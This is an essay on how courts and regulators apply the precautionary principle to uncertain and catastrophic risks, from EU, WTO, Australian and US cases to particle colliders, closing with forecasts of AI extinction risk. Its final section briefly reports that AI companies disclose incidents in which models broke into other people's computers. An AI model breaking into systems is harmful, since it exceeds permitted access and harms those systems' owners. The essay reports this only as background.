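The court left the risk threshold to the authorities. They decide what probability and severity of harm society should not accept, and they may consider whether the harm would be delayed or irreversible. Judges intervene only if the authority makes a manifest error, misuses its powers or clearly exceeds its discretion. The authority must also obtain as thorough a scientific assessment as time and data allow. Segnana reports that if it rejects its expert committee's opinion, it must give reasons of at least the same scientific level as the opinion.

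The virginiamycin ban met these conditions. The Council could cite three scientific studies on the link between antibiotics in feed and resistance in humans. Doctors had seen resistance to antibiotics around the world, and the court regarded such resistance as virtually irreversible. Pfizer argued that newer antibiotics could treat resistant infections, but the court thought it legitimate to preserve as many antibiotics as possible. The Danish laboratory's worry about future use also proved reasonable, since the United States approved another streptogramin for serious human infections in 1999.

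The authority chooses the threshold and judges look only for manifest errors, so the rule against hypothetical risks mostly governs how the authority prepares its case. Segnana approves of this arrangement because scientists have no mandate to decide which risks a society should accept. A careless government can still lose under the rule. In 2003 the European Court of Justice ruled against Denmark for keeping out foods with added vitamins on the ground that Danes had no nutritional need for them. Denmark had not assessed the actual danger of each product, as it was required to do.

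Later rulings have left the *Pfizer* approach in place. In 2021, Bayer lost its final appeal against EU restrictions on its insecticides that can harm bees. The Court of Justice held that an authority acting under the precautionary principle does not need an exhaustive risk assessment. In *Blaise* (2019), the subject of *Fact or Fiction*, activists on trial for defacing cans of weedkiller argued that the EU's pesticide law was too lax to satisfy the principle. The court upheld the law and read the principle as requiring rules that give authorities enough information to assess a pesticide's risks. Precaution can therefore also be a reason to demand better tests from applicants.

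### Cockles in the Wadden Sea

Two years after *Pfizer*, the European Court of Justice applied the same principle far more strictly in *Waddenvereniging and Vogelbeschermingsvereniging* (2004), usually called *Waddenzee*. The case concerned a shallow coastal sea in the Netherlands that EU law protects for its birds. The Dutch government licensed boats to dredge cockles there each year. It closed some areas to dredging and, when food was scarce, reserved enough to meet 60% of the birds' average needs. Two conservation groups said the dredging permanently damaged the seabed and starved oystercatchers and eider ducks. Most of the studies the government had consulted did not clearly show a significant effect.

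The Habitats Directive, the EU law on protected sites, sets two tests for such a project, and the court interpreted both in light of the precautionary principle. An official must order a full assessment unless objective information excludes a significant effect on the site. After the assessment, the official must refuse the project unless "no reasonable scientific doubt remains" that it will not harm the site. Dutch policy had been slightly less strict, giving conservation the benefit of the doubt only when the doubt was "obvious". The court also treated each annual licence as a new project, so the industry could not rely on having dredged there for years.

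Inconclusive studies counted against the cockle fishers under the Habitats Directive, although the same studies would have helped their case under most of the laws discussed so far. The government ended mechanical cockle dredging in the Wadden Sea from 2005 and compensated the companies.

*Pfizer* and *Waddenzee* differ because the two statutes set different defaults. The feed-additive law let authorities withdraw a product for serious reasons of human health, so the Council needed evidence that such reasons existed. The precautionary principle made this easier to show but did not oblige the Council to act, and the Council left four other antibiotics on the market. The Habitats Directive forbids a project until officials have "ascertained" that it will not harm the site, so precaution there takes away their discretion. If scientists are 80% confident that an activity is harmless and have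 respectable reasons for the remaining doubt, the Council could ban or allow it under the feed law, but a minister could not approve it under the Habitats Directive.

The strict rule also has a narrow scope. It protects the conservation aims of listed sites, and an effect that does not undermine those aims does not count as significant. The doubt must be reasonable and scientific, so a neighbour's hunch would not be enough. The Directive also lets a government approve a harmful project for "imperative reasons of overriding public interest" if no alternative exists and the government compensates for the damage elsewhere in the network of protected sites. These conditions are stricter for sites with priority habitats or species.

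The Court of Justice tightened the *Waddenzee* test in 2018, in another Dutch case. A Dutch programme had allowed farms and builders to emit more nitrogen near protected sites, partly because officials expected future measures to reduce pollution. The court held that an assessment may not count the benefits of such measures unless those benefits are certain at the time. The Dutch Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, struck down the programme in May 2019, which held up an estimated 18,000 projects. Many of them would each have added very little nitrogen. A rule that requires refusal when doubt remains is disruptive when it applies to ordinary house-building, though the disruption in the Netherlands was partly the result of decades of delay in cutting farm pollution.

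### Hormones and salmon

A ban that satisfies a country's own courts may still break its trade commitments. Under a World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement on food safety and animal and plant diseases, a member that restricts imports to protect health must base the restriction on a risk assessment and must not maintain it without sufficient scientific evidence. Two 1998 rulings by the WTO's Appellate Body settled what kind of risk the assessment must address.

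In *EC–Hormones*, the United States and Canada challenged a European ban on beef from cattle treated with growth hormones. The Appellate Body held that a ban must rest on a real risk, not on the "theoretical uncertainty" that always remains because science can never show that a substance will never do harm. But it also held that the panel below was wrong to require that harm be probable. The agreement refers to the "potential" for adverse effects from food, which means that they are possible, and it sets no minimum size of risk. Governments may rely on respected scientists who hold a minority view.

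The European ban still failed. The general studies showed that the hormones could cause cancer, but did not examine residues in meat from treated cattle. One scientist, George Lucier, told the panel that about 110,000 of every million women would develop breast cancer, and estimated that eating such meat would cause one of those cases. The Appellate Body gave his estimate little weight because he had not based it on studies of the residues themselves. Even a one-in-a-million risk could have supported the ban if Europe had investigated it properly.

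In *Australia–Salmon*, Australia had kept out uncooked Canadian salmon for fear of bringing in fish diseases. For diseases, the agreement requires an evaluation of the "likelihood" that they will enter and spread, and the Appellate Body read likelihood as probability. Australia's experts therefore had to evaluate how probable each disease was, in words or numbers, rather than just list diseases that might arrive. They had not done this adequately, and Australia had let in bait herring and ornamental fish that posed at least as great a danger. The Appellate Body accepted, however, that a country may choose to tolerate no risk at all.

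A country with a zero-risk policy can therefore ban a product because of a very small risk, provided it has investigated that risk. The agreement makes an exception when the scientific evidence is insufficient for that investigation. A government may then restrict imports provisionally, but it must look for better evidence and review the measure within a reasonable time. The Appellate Body saw the precautionary principle reflected in this exception but refused to treat the principle as a general excuse for breaking the agreement's other rules.

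The WTO cannot annul a ban. The European Union kept its ban, and from 1999 the United States and Canada imposed tariffs on EU exports in response.

### A phone mast in Cheltenham

The fullest judicial account of the principle in a planning case comes from a dispute over two antennas. Telstra, an Australian phone company, wanted to put them on the roof of a recreation club in Cheltenham, a Sydney suburb with poor mobile coverage. Residents feared the radiation. The local council refused the application, although its officers had recommended approval. Telstra appealed to the Land and Environment Court of New South Wales. Justice Preston heard the case, as InforMEA's *Telstra Corporation Limited v Hornsby Shire Council* (2006) records. He did not have to defer to the council, because on this kind of appeal the court decides the application afresh in the council's place.

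The planning statute did not mention precaution in its list of matters to consider. Preston found it in the duty to consider "the public interest", which he read together with the statute's aim of encouraging sustainable development. Bateman and Cashmere (2006), in *Getting connected with the precautionary principle*, set out his test. Two conditions must hold before the principle applies at all:

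1. There is a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage.
2. There is scientific uncertainty about the nature and scope of that threat.

Residents' views can help show how serious a threat is, and Preston listed public concern among the relevant factors, along with the scale, duration and reversibility of the damage. But scientific evidence must support the threat. The two conditions, evidence of a threat and doubt about it, are compatible if the first requires only a scientifically reasonable scenario of harm. The asbestos-like fibres in Lake Superior would probably have met both conditions, because doctors had a respectable theory of how swallowed fibres might cause cancer and no one could confirm it.

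If both conditions hold, the burden of proof shifts to the developer. The decision-maker must assume that the threat is real unless the developer shows that it does not exist or is negligible. A developer who fails to show this may still get approval, because the decision-maker weighs the assumed damage against the project's benefits, along with other considerations. Any precaution must also be proportionate to the threat. Preston favoured adaptive management, in which the operator starts a project under close monitoring and adjusts it if problems appear. He warned against using the principle to avoid all risks.

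Suppose credible but disputed research gives a 20% chance that a new drain would destroy a wetland. Under the ordinary more-likely-than-not standard, the objectors would fail to prove damage. Under Preston's test, the planner assumes the drain would destroy the wetland unless the developer can show otherwise, then weighs that loss against the drain's benefits. The planner could still approve the drain if, for example, a town would flood without it.

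In the phone mast case, Telstra's expert and a court-appointed expert agreed that the radiation "would not conceivably cause any adverse biological health effect", and the council relied mainly on objectors who were not experts. Preston found no evidence of a serious threat, so the first condition was not met and the burden did not shift. He gave the residents' fears little weight because they had no reasonable basis in evidence, and he approved the mast. Seven years later, the North Carolina court in the Roanoke Rapids phone tower case reached the same result using the rule against speculation, without any precautionary principle.

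### Wind turbines in Ontario

A legislature can also set the test so high that precaution has hardly any effect. Ontario's government approved an eight-turbine wind farm in Chatham-Kent in November 2010, and a resident, Katie Erickson, and a local group appealed to the province's Environmental Review Tribunal. The statute, quoted in the tribunal's *Middlesex-Lambton Wind Action Group Inc. v. Director, Ministry of the Environment*, allowed appeals only on the grounds that the project "will cause" serious harm to human health or serious and irreversible harm to plants, animals or the natural environment.

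In *Erickson v. Director, Ministry of the Environment* (2011), Ontario's Environmental Review Tribunal rejected the appeal because the opponents had not shown that the turbines would cause serious harm. Much of their evidence was "exploratory", according to Mondaq, and several experts thought the research was too new to support reliable conclusions. The tribunal did find that turbines carried "some risks and uncertainties" that deserved further study, but this did not change the outcome. Preston might have treated that finding as a reason to consider shifting the burden of proof, at least if he thought the possible harm serious enough.

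Later cases confirmed how demanding the wording was. The proposed Bornish wind farm could have threatened a pair of bald eagles nesting nearby. The tribunal upheld the approval because, according to Mondaq's *ERT's Bornish Wind Farm Decision Requires Sufficient Evidence*, opponents had to show on a balance of probabilities that serious and irreversible harm *would* occur. The test could be met, as it was when the tribunal found that parts of the Settlers Landing project would cause such harm to the natural environment. Aird & Berlis' *Environmental Review Tribunal Finds Serious Harm in Settlers Landing Wind Appeal* (2015) notes that this was only the second finding of its kind.

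On human health, the result in *Erickson* has held up reasonably well. In 2014 Health Canada published a study of 1,238 people living at various distances from turbines. It found no association between turbine noise and illness or poor sleep, though annoyance increased with noise. But the tribunal did not have that study in 2011, and its test would have produced the same decision even if the later research had linked turbine noise to illness or poor sleep.

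Ontario did take precautions earlier in the process, through regulations that generally kept large turbines at least 550 metres from homes. A legislature may reasonably set one safe distance for all wind farms and then make it hard to challenge in individual cases. This works only if whoever writes the rule considers the uncertain harms, because the people who appeal later can do little about them.

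### Small chances in New Zealand law

New Zealand's Resource Management Act 1991 required officials to consider a project's effects on the environment, and section 3 defined "effect" to include "any potential effect of low probability which has a high potential impact". Officials therefore still had to consider a possible explosion even if the applicant pointed out that it was unlikely. In December 2025 the government introduced two bills to replace the Act, the Planning Bill and the Natural Environment Bill, so whether this wording survives depends on the new legislation.

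The definition made unlikely disasters relevant without setting how much weight they should get. In 1998 the country's Environment Court considered a phone mast next to Shirley Primary School in Christchurch. It took the possible health effects seriously, judged the risk of cancer to be extremely low, and let the mast go ahead. Objectors still needed evidence, but they could use it to prove a small chance of a large harm. Pennsylvania's zoning test requires a high probability of harm, so it gives objectors no obvious way to argue on that basis.

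The laws differ most when the evidence of harm is credible but weak. Suppose sound but disputed research gives a 10% chance that a factory's wastewater would permanently destroy the shellfish beds in a protected lagoon. Suppose also that each law in the table covers the case.

| Approach | What follows from a 10% chance of permanent damage |
|---|---|
| EU feed-additive law (*Pfizer*) | The authority may refuse if it considers a risk of that size unacceptable |
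| EU Habitats Directive (*Waddenzee*) | The authority must refuse, unless the public-interest exception applies |
| New South Wales (*Telstra*) | The factory must show that the threat is negligible. If it cannot, the authority assumes the damage and weighs it against the benefits |
| New Zealand's 1991 Act | The authority must consider the damage as a low-probability effect, and may still approve |
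| Ontario (*Erickson*) | The approval stands, because the damage is unlikely |

### Does precaution condemn every option?

The best-known objection to the principle comes from the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whose *Laws of Fear* (2005) argued that the strong version is incoherent rather than too strict. Nearly every course of action creates some risk, including regulation and doing nothing. If any risk is enough to forbid an activity until somebody proves it safe, the principle forbids the activity, the ban and every compromise between them. Refusing the Cheltenham mast, for example, might have left somebody unable to phone for an ambulance.

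Sunstein thought the precautionary principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others. They worry about dangers that come easily to mind, feel losses more keenly than missed gains, and tend to trust whatever seems natural. For example, a new reactor frightens people more than an old coal plant does. Sunstein would still keep a version of the principle for catastrophes.

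His argument against the strongest version of the principle is very hard to answer. It is much weaker against the version courts apply, which requires a plausible threat before precaution begins and a proportionate response afterwards. Under the evidence requirement, the danger from the mast's radiation would not have counted, but the danger of a missed emergency call would have, so the principle would not have ruled out both options. Proportionality also lets a regulator choose a milder measure than refusal, such as a trial period or a wider buffer around the site.

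The reply is weaker when there is good evidence of danger on both sides. Germany's decision to close its nuclear plants removed a small chance of a terrible accident. But coal replaced much of the lost electricity, and the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. Both threats are plausible enough to meet a court's evidence requirement, so somebody has to compare them. Preston's test allows this because the assumed damage is only one consideration. The *Waddenzee* test initially does not, because it covers only harm to the protected site, but the Directive's exception can then bring in human health and safety.

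Kaivanto offers a way to make the comparison by treating the weak principle as a balance between two mistakes, wrongly blocking a technology and wrongly allowing it. Under his model, if the available science cannot distinguish dangerous technologies from safe ones at all, a regulator should block when the expected loss from wrongly blocking is smaller than the expected loss from wrongly allowing. The comparison of losses in the ammonia example followed the same rule. When the science is somewhat informative, the model also has a middle range in which the regulator should wait and monitor.

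The strong version does not fit this model, because it treats the harm as something no benefit can outweigh. Kaivanto finds the same fault in some of its opponents, such as the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank that argued in 2019 that speculative concerns should not hold back the concrete benefits of AI. Kaivanto calls this a mirror image of the strongest precautionary principle. The Foundation's argument gives almost no weight to the harm of wrongly approving a technology, just as the strongest principle gives almost none to the harm of wrongly refusing one.

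For technologies in the middle range, Kaivanto suggests regulatory sandboxes, supervised trials of limited length and scale. A small trial limits the loss if the technology proves dangerous, and it produces evidence for the final decision. The loss is limited only if the harm stays inside the trial, and he considers the limits of sandboxes especially relevant to general-purpose AI.

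## What if the harm would be catastrophic and nobody can estimate its probability?

Even a very small chance of disaster can justify refusal if the disaster is large enough. Let *p* be the probability of the disaster, *H* the loss if it happens, and *B* the benefit lost by refusing. Refusal is the better choice when *p* × *H* is greater than *B*, so the lowest probability that justifies it is *p*\* = *B*/*H*. (The formula from the ammonia example, *B*/(*B* + *L*), gives almost the same result when the loss is far larger than the benefit.)

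Suppose a hypothetical new technology would bring $10 billion in benefits, and its worst accident would cost $10 trillion. The expected cost of the accident exceeds the benefits if its probability is above 0.1%. Judge Wright expressed the same idea without the arithmetic in *Ethyl*, when he wrote of a lesser risk of a greater harm. If experts' estimates of the probability run from 0.001% to 5%, they fall on both sides of that threshold.

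| Probability of the accident | Expected loss | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | $100 million | Approve |
| 0.1% | $10 billion | Neither |
| 5% | $500 billion | Refuse |

The threshold lies inside the range, so the formula gives no answer until somebody picks a probability. Averaging the extremes doesn't help much, because the result depends on which average is used. The ordinary average is about 2.5%, which supports refusal. But the extremes differ by a factor of 5,000, so many statisticians would prefer the geometric mean (the square root of their product), which is about 0.07% and supports approval. A wide range prevents a decision only when the threshold lies inside it. If the benefit were $1 trillion, the threshold would be 10%, and an official could approve without knowing which expert was right.

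*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay on risk assessment, defends using rough numbers anyway. It points out that officials often have to rely on imprecise and contested probabilities drawn from expert judgement, and that doing nothing is also a choice. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 had no large statistical trials either, but they had damaged seals from earlier flights as evidence, and nobody has comparable evidence for an accident without precedent.

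### When the safety argument may be wrong

Sometimes experts do agree on a probability, and it is reassuringly tiny. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why an official should hesitate to accept it. A report that puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion really gives the risk on the assumption that its own argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the soundness of the argument. Then:

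P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The first half of the formula, for a sound argument, comes to just under one in a billion. The second half, for a flawed one, comes to one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

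Assuming a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received the same scrutiny as papers in leading journals. Experts also make mistakes when the stakes are high. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons. The actual yield was 15 megatons because their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

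A more relevant example is the safety report for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in New York State. Some people feared it might create "strange matter" that would convert the whole Earth into strange matter too. A key analysis put the risk below two in a billion per year, using an argument of about 30 steps. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3%. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a serious flaw. The report had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but nobody would be around to observe a planet that had not survived. Their corrected analysis put the risk below one in a trillion per year, which is lower than the original figure.

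The method's weak point is P(X | not A), the probability that a flaw hides a danger, because its value is usually a guess. In the example above, changing it from one in a thousand to one in a million lowers the total to about two in a billion, while changing it to one in ten raises the total to about one in 10,000. Ord and colleagues admit that we have very little idea what value to choose, so their argument is a good reason to distrust a tiny probability but does not provide a better estimate.

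Allowing for the possibility that a safety argument is wrong also changes fewer decisions than one might expect. If the threshold for refusal is 0.1%, a risk of one in a million is still far too small to justify it. The possibility of error matters more when the safety argument is weak. If the argument has a 20% chance of being wrong, and the chance of disaster would then be 1%, the total risk is at least 0.2%, which is enough to justify refusal.

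The chance that a safety argument is flawed also matters when the potential harm is far larger than $10 trillion. For the Large Hadron Collider, run by the European physics organisation CERN near Geneva, Ord and colleagues assumed a disaster would kill at least 6.5 billion people, the world population at the time. If society would accept no more than 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment, the risk from a flawed argument must be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the chance of a flaw is only 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%, and they thought nobody had justified a figure that low. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one of the collider's own safety analysts spoke of odds below 1 in 10<sup>40</sup>. A court can ignore such a number because the chance that the reasoning behind it is wrong must be vastly greater.

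The best remedy is a set of independent arguments for safety. The collider's safety analysis of black holes had three. Established theory predicts that microscopic black holes would evaporate at once. If they didn't, they should keep any electric charge, and the Earth would then have survived billions of years of trapping similar ones made by cosmic rays. If that was wrong as well, black holes capable of destroying the Earth quickly would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If three arguments each have a 1 in 100 chance of failing and are independent, the chance that all three fail is 1 in a million. A licensing body can ask an applicant for this kind of evidence even when it cannot estimate the true probability of harm.

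### Planning for the worst case

If nobody can defend a probability, an official might try to decide without one by using the maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Approving the invented technology could at worst lose $10 trillion, while refusing it could at worst forgo $10 billion in benefits, so maximin favours refusal.

As a general rule maximin is absurd, because it would stop people crossing the road to collect a prize, so its defenders limit its use. In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, adapting conditions from John Rawls, proposed using it only when decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, care relatively little about gains beyond what the safe option guarantees, and could face an unacceptable outcome under the other options. He added that the feared outcomes must be realistic. Sunstein, the critic of the strong precautionary principle,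 accepts a similar rule for catastrophes, provided that avoiding the worst case is not itself too burdensome.

Gardiner's condition about gains is often hard to meet. A company's profits may be easy to give up, but a medicine or a source of clean power could save many lives, and someone has to judge how much those benefits matter. The condition that outcomes be realistic is meant to exclude invented catastrophes, but an official who can't estimate a probability at all may struggle to say whether an outcome is realistic.

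The law professor Vermeule (2017) raises two further objections in *Rationally Arbitrary Decisions in Administrative Law*. The first, much like Sunstein's complaint about precaution, is that acting and not acting may both risk catastrophe. Sharp economic cuts to prevent disastrous climate change, for example, could conceivably start wars. The second is that decision theory does not require pessimism. An official could just as rationally choose the option with the best possible outcome, or compare options by a weighted average of their worst and best outcomes.

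The second objection helps optimists less than it seems to. Approving the hypothetical technology would bring $10 billion at best and cost $10 trillion at worst, while refusing it would change nothing. Approval is the better choice only if the official gives the worst case a weight below about 0.1%. Almost everyone would therefore refuse, including someone who weighted the best and worst cases equally.

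This also shows how easily an opponent could block a project by inventing a catastrophe. If the opponent persuades the official to consider a loss of $1,000 trillion, the necessary weight falls to 0.001% without any evidence. The expected-value formula has the same defect, since a large enough *H* makes any *p* sufficient. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which a mugger persuades a victim to hand over his wallet by promising an enormous reward. *Big Bang, Low Bar* argues that the problem does not arise for AI because the claimed probabilities are far from tiny, but this argument holds only if those probabilities are reliable.

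Ord and colleagues offer a more general answer. Nobody can rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world, but without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two possibilities cancel out. This reasoning works for pencils but less well for a new technology with a vaguely plausible mechanism for catastrophe, because the chance of catastrophe from allowing it need not equal the chance from refusing it.

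Under US environmental regulations issued in 1978, an agency that could not get important information about a project's effects had to describe the worst that might happen. Agencies spent time on implausible scenarios, and in 1986 the government instead required them to summarise the credible scientific evidence. The Supreme Court upheld the change in 1989, observing that the old rule had overemphasised highly speculative harms. Even under the old rule, an agency could describe the worst case and still approve the project.

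### Waiting for better evidence

A regulator can also postpone the decision. Waiting is valuable when a mistake would be expensive or impossible to reverse, because the regulator can still approve the technology later but may not be able to undo the harm from approving it now.

Suppose the probability of the $10 trillion accident is 0.05%, half the threshold. Approving now has an expected value of about $5 billion: the $10 billion benefit minus a $5 billion expected loss. Now suppose a one-year study would show for certain whether the technology is dangerous, and the delay would cost $1 billion of the benefit. Waiting is then worth about $9 billion, because the technology will almost certainly turn out to be safe and the official can refuse it if it doesn't. Waiting for the study would be worthwhile if the delay cost less than about $5 billion, even though the risk is too low to justify a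 permanent refusal.

If the study would reveal nothing, the delay wastes $1 billion. This is the main objection to waiting, and it is serious under deep uncertainty, when an official often can't know in advance what more research will show. Vermeule calls this an infinite regress, since finding out how much research is worthwhile also takes research. At some point the official has to stop researching and decide, like a mushroom picker who must start picking without knowing whether there are better mushrooms further on. Delay can also lead to deaths, as it does when useful drugs are held up.

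Courts have disagreed with Vermeule about when an agency may stop studying a question and decide. The Fish and Wildlife Service wanted to take Yellowstone's grizzly bears off the list of threatened species, although the whitebark pine, one of their main foods, was in decline. It thought the bears would adapt but acknowledged that their response was uncertain. In 2011 a federal appeals court asked why this uncertainty favoured delisting the bears now instead of doing more study, and ruled against the Service when it found no good answer. Vermeule thinks the judges demanded a reason that nobody could give. Their question seems fair, though, because the Service could have left the bears on the list while it learned more.

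Vermeule does accept that a court should intervene when an agency could easily reduce its uncertainty. The National Park Service let more cruise ships into Glacier Bay in Alaska without a full environmental study, although its own records showed that inexpensive research could answer the open questions. A court made it do the study, and Vermeule agrees with the result.

### Choosing without a reason

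Sometimes the law requires an agency to decide when no affordable research will help. Vermeule argues that the agency may then act on a second-order reason, which is a reason to make some choice, without what he calls a first-order reason, which is a reason to prefer one option to the other.

Vermeule's main example is a desert lizard. The Secretary of the Interior had to decide whether it was a threatened species, but scientists had discredited the old method of estimating its numbers, counting droppings, and a newer method was not yet reliable. The Secretary found that the lizards were surviving across most of their range. An appeals court overturned the finding because the evidence did not support it. According to Vermeule, the evidence would not have supported the opposite finding either, so the court could have struck down whatever the Secretary decided. Judge John Noonan wrote in dissent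 that "in a guessing contest one might defer to the government umpire," and Vermeule agrees with him.

Vermeule would extend this deference to an agency's choice between optimistic and pessimistic assumptions, and in some cases even to a decision made by flipping a coin. On his view, if nobody can estimate a technology's risk, a court should uphold a cautious agency's decision to refuse it and would equally have to uphold a bolder agency's decision to approve it.

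An agency could claim uncertainty to hide a political motive. Vermeule replies that officials can lie about their reasons in any kind of case, and that courts can use the usual methods to catch them, such as questioning the agency's experts. But one of those methods is to check whether the agency's reasons fit its decision, which helps little when the agency does not have to give reasons for its choice.

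Courts have not adopted Vermeule's view. Under *State Farm*, the airbag case, an agency cannot justify a decision merely by citing uncertainty. In a later immigration case, Justice Kagan wrote that the Court would reverse a policy based on a coin flip "in an instant". Vermeule thinks her remark may apply only to agencies that ignore the purposes of their statute. He also assumes that the statute leaves the agency a choice, but since *Loper Bright*, judges decide for themselves whether it does.

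Many licensing statutes leave less room for arbitrary choice than there was in the lizard case, because they specify which side loses when the evidence is insufficient. The FDA, for example, must refuse an untested drug, and lack of information is a valid reason for doing so.

### Black holes in court

Lawsuits against particle colliders are a clear test of how courts treat a claim that the world might end. In March 2008 Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho sued in a federal court in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, which they feared would produce black holes or strange matter. They argued that the US Department of Energy, which had helped pay for the machine, had not properly studied its environmental effects. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) notes that the court dismissed *Sancho v. Department of Energy* for lack of jurisdiction. The American contribution was too small a part of the project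 to trigger the duty to study those effects, so the judge did not have to decide whether the fear was reasonable.

If she had reached that question, the usual test for a preliminary injunction would have been little help. *The Black Hole Case* argues that the test begins to break down when the feared harm is the end of the planet. A one-in-a-thousand chance of destroying the Earth would fail the likelihood test in *Winter*, which the Supreme Court decided later that year, although hardly anyone would think the experiment worth that risk. A judge who instead multiplied the harm by its probability might have to stop any experiment that somebody called a threat to the planet.

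The German courts did address the fear itself. A German woman living in Zurich, about 220 kilometres from the collider, wanted her government to use its position in CERN to limit the collider's energy to levels that older colliders had already reached. She thought the Earth had less than five years left in the worst case. The Bundesverfassungsgericht (2010), which had decided the *Kalkar* case, declined to hear her complaint.

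The court's reasoning was more favourable to worried citizens than the result suggests. As in *Kalkar*, the judges lowered the required probability as the potential harm grew, and they held that science must practically exclude an apocalyptic outcome. The state must take precautions and refrain from contributing to the risk if there is a comprehensible way for such a disaster to happen and experts discuss it or at least cannot fully exclude it.

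But the person who gives the warning must first present a coherent account of how the disaster would happen. The complainant relied partly on ideas, such as an "atto-quasar", that by her own account nobody had published or even outlined. She also argued that the government had to disprove her warning by experiment. The Bundesverfassungsgericht replied that this would let people block any research project by devising a suitable warning, and that she still had to show a conceivable connection between the experiment and the harm, even if the harm was the destruction of the Earth. *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010), a news report, described her as "unable to give a coherent account of how her fears would come about".

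Requiring a route to the harm that survives expert criticism is probably the best available answer to invented catastrophes, because such a route is much harder to make up than the harm itself. The court did not require a probability, so a warning about a new technology could succeed even when nobody can calculate the odds.

The rule can still miss real dangers. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody knew then that radioactive decay heats it from within. If a hazard depended on such an undiscovered process, nobody could coherently explain it until it was too late. The Bundesverfassungsgericht held that general distrust of the laws of physics is not enough, and treated doubt beyond the limits of present knowledge as residual risk. Ord and colleagues would count some of that doubt in P(not A). The court's approach is easier to apply, since a judge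 can examine a proposed mechanism but can hardly estimate the chance that physics is wrong.

### Terrorists at a nuclear plant

It is much clearer how a terrorist attack on a nuclear site would cause harm, but its probability is just as hard to estimate. In 2001 Pacific Gas and Electric applied to store spent fuel in up to 140 casks at its Diablo Canyon plant in California. A local group, the San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, wanted the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's review under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) to cover the effects of an attack. The Commission refused, partly because it thought an attack was too remote and its probability impossible to quantify.

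Judge Thomas rejected that reasoning in *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2006), writing for the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. An agency does not need the probability of an attack to work out how terrorists might strike, which parts of a site are vulnerable and how much radiation might escape. The Commission had required plants to prepare for hypothetical attackers since 1977, and after September 2001 it had begun a "top to bottom" security review. This work was hard to reconcile with the claim that a useful assessment was impossible.

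Thomas did not tell the Commission to refuse the licence, and expressly left the merits open. NEPA requires only a study. The Justice Department asked in a Supreme Court brief whether an agency must consider a risk that it cannot quantify well enough to help it decide, but the Court declined to take the case. The Commission then prepared a supplementary assessment, and the Ninth Circuit rejected the group's challenge to it in *San Luis Obispo Mothers v. NRC* (2011). The court still followed the 2006 ruling in *SDNBCC v. USDOD* (2016), where it required the Navy to consider an attack on a site in downtown San Diego but found that the Navy had done so adequately.

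The Third Circuit came to the opposite conclusion in March 2009, in a case where New Jersey wanted the Commission to study an attack from the air before letting the Oyster Creek plant run for another 20 years. Legal Planet's *NEPA and terrorism* (2009) describes the split between the two courts. They disagreed mainly about causation. In a 1983 case about residents' anxiety over restarting a reactor at Three Mile Island, the Supreme Court had held that NEPA covers only effects with a "reasonably close causal relationship" to a change in the environment. The Third Circuit applied that test and reasoned that the terrorists, not the licence, would cause an attack. Thomas had thought the test irrelevant because the 1983 case concerned the psychological effects of a risk, not whether the feared event might happen.

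Under the Third Circuit's answer, an agency's duty would depend on who causes the harm, even if an accident and an attack would release the same radiation. That makes little sense for a safety regulator, which has to protect people from both, though it may suit a statute about environmental studies. After *Seven County*, in which the Supreme Court told courts to defer to agencies on the scope of such studies, judges would probably be less willing to follow the Ninth Circuit.

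## How well grounded are risk estimates for frontier AI?

A body that licensed frontier models would receive plenty of evidence. Forecasters estimate the chance of catastrophe, evaluators test what models can do, and researchers run trials to measure how much they help people. Companies publish safety reports on new models and have started to disclose incidents in which their models broke into other people's computers. Most of this evidence concerns what a model can do or has already done. To apply a risk threshold like the ones for reactors, the body would also need to know how likely a model is to cause serious harm, and the evidence for that is much weaker.

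### Forecasts of catastrophe

The most careful forecasting exercise is probably the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022. AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting other events, spent months trying to persuade each other. They gave these chances that AI would cause human extinction by 2100:

| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
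|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

Few of them changed their minds. AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed a much larger group, 2,778 AI researchers, in 2023. Their median estimate was 5% for the chance of AI causing extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, and 10% when the question counted only cases in which humans had failed to control AI. The second outcome cannot be more likely than the first, so the wording evidently affected the answers.

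Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not act on such numbers. A forecaster can justify a probability with similar past events, as a car insurer does, or with a reliable theory. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a catastrophic asteroid impact because they have observed thousands of small impacts and know how size relates to frequency. Nothing like extinction by AI has happened, and no comparable theory covers technological progress and governments' responses to it. Narayanan and Kapoor call the estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers" because they rest only on personal judgement.

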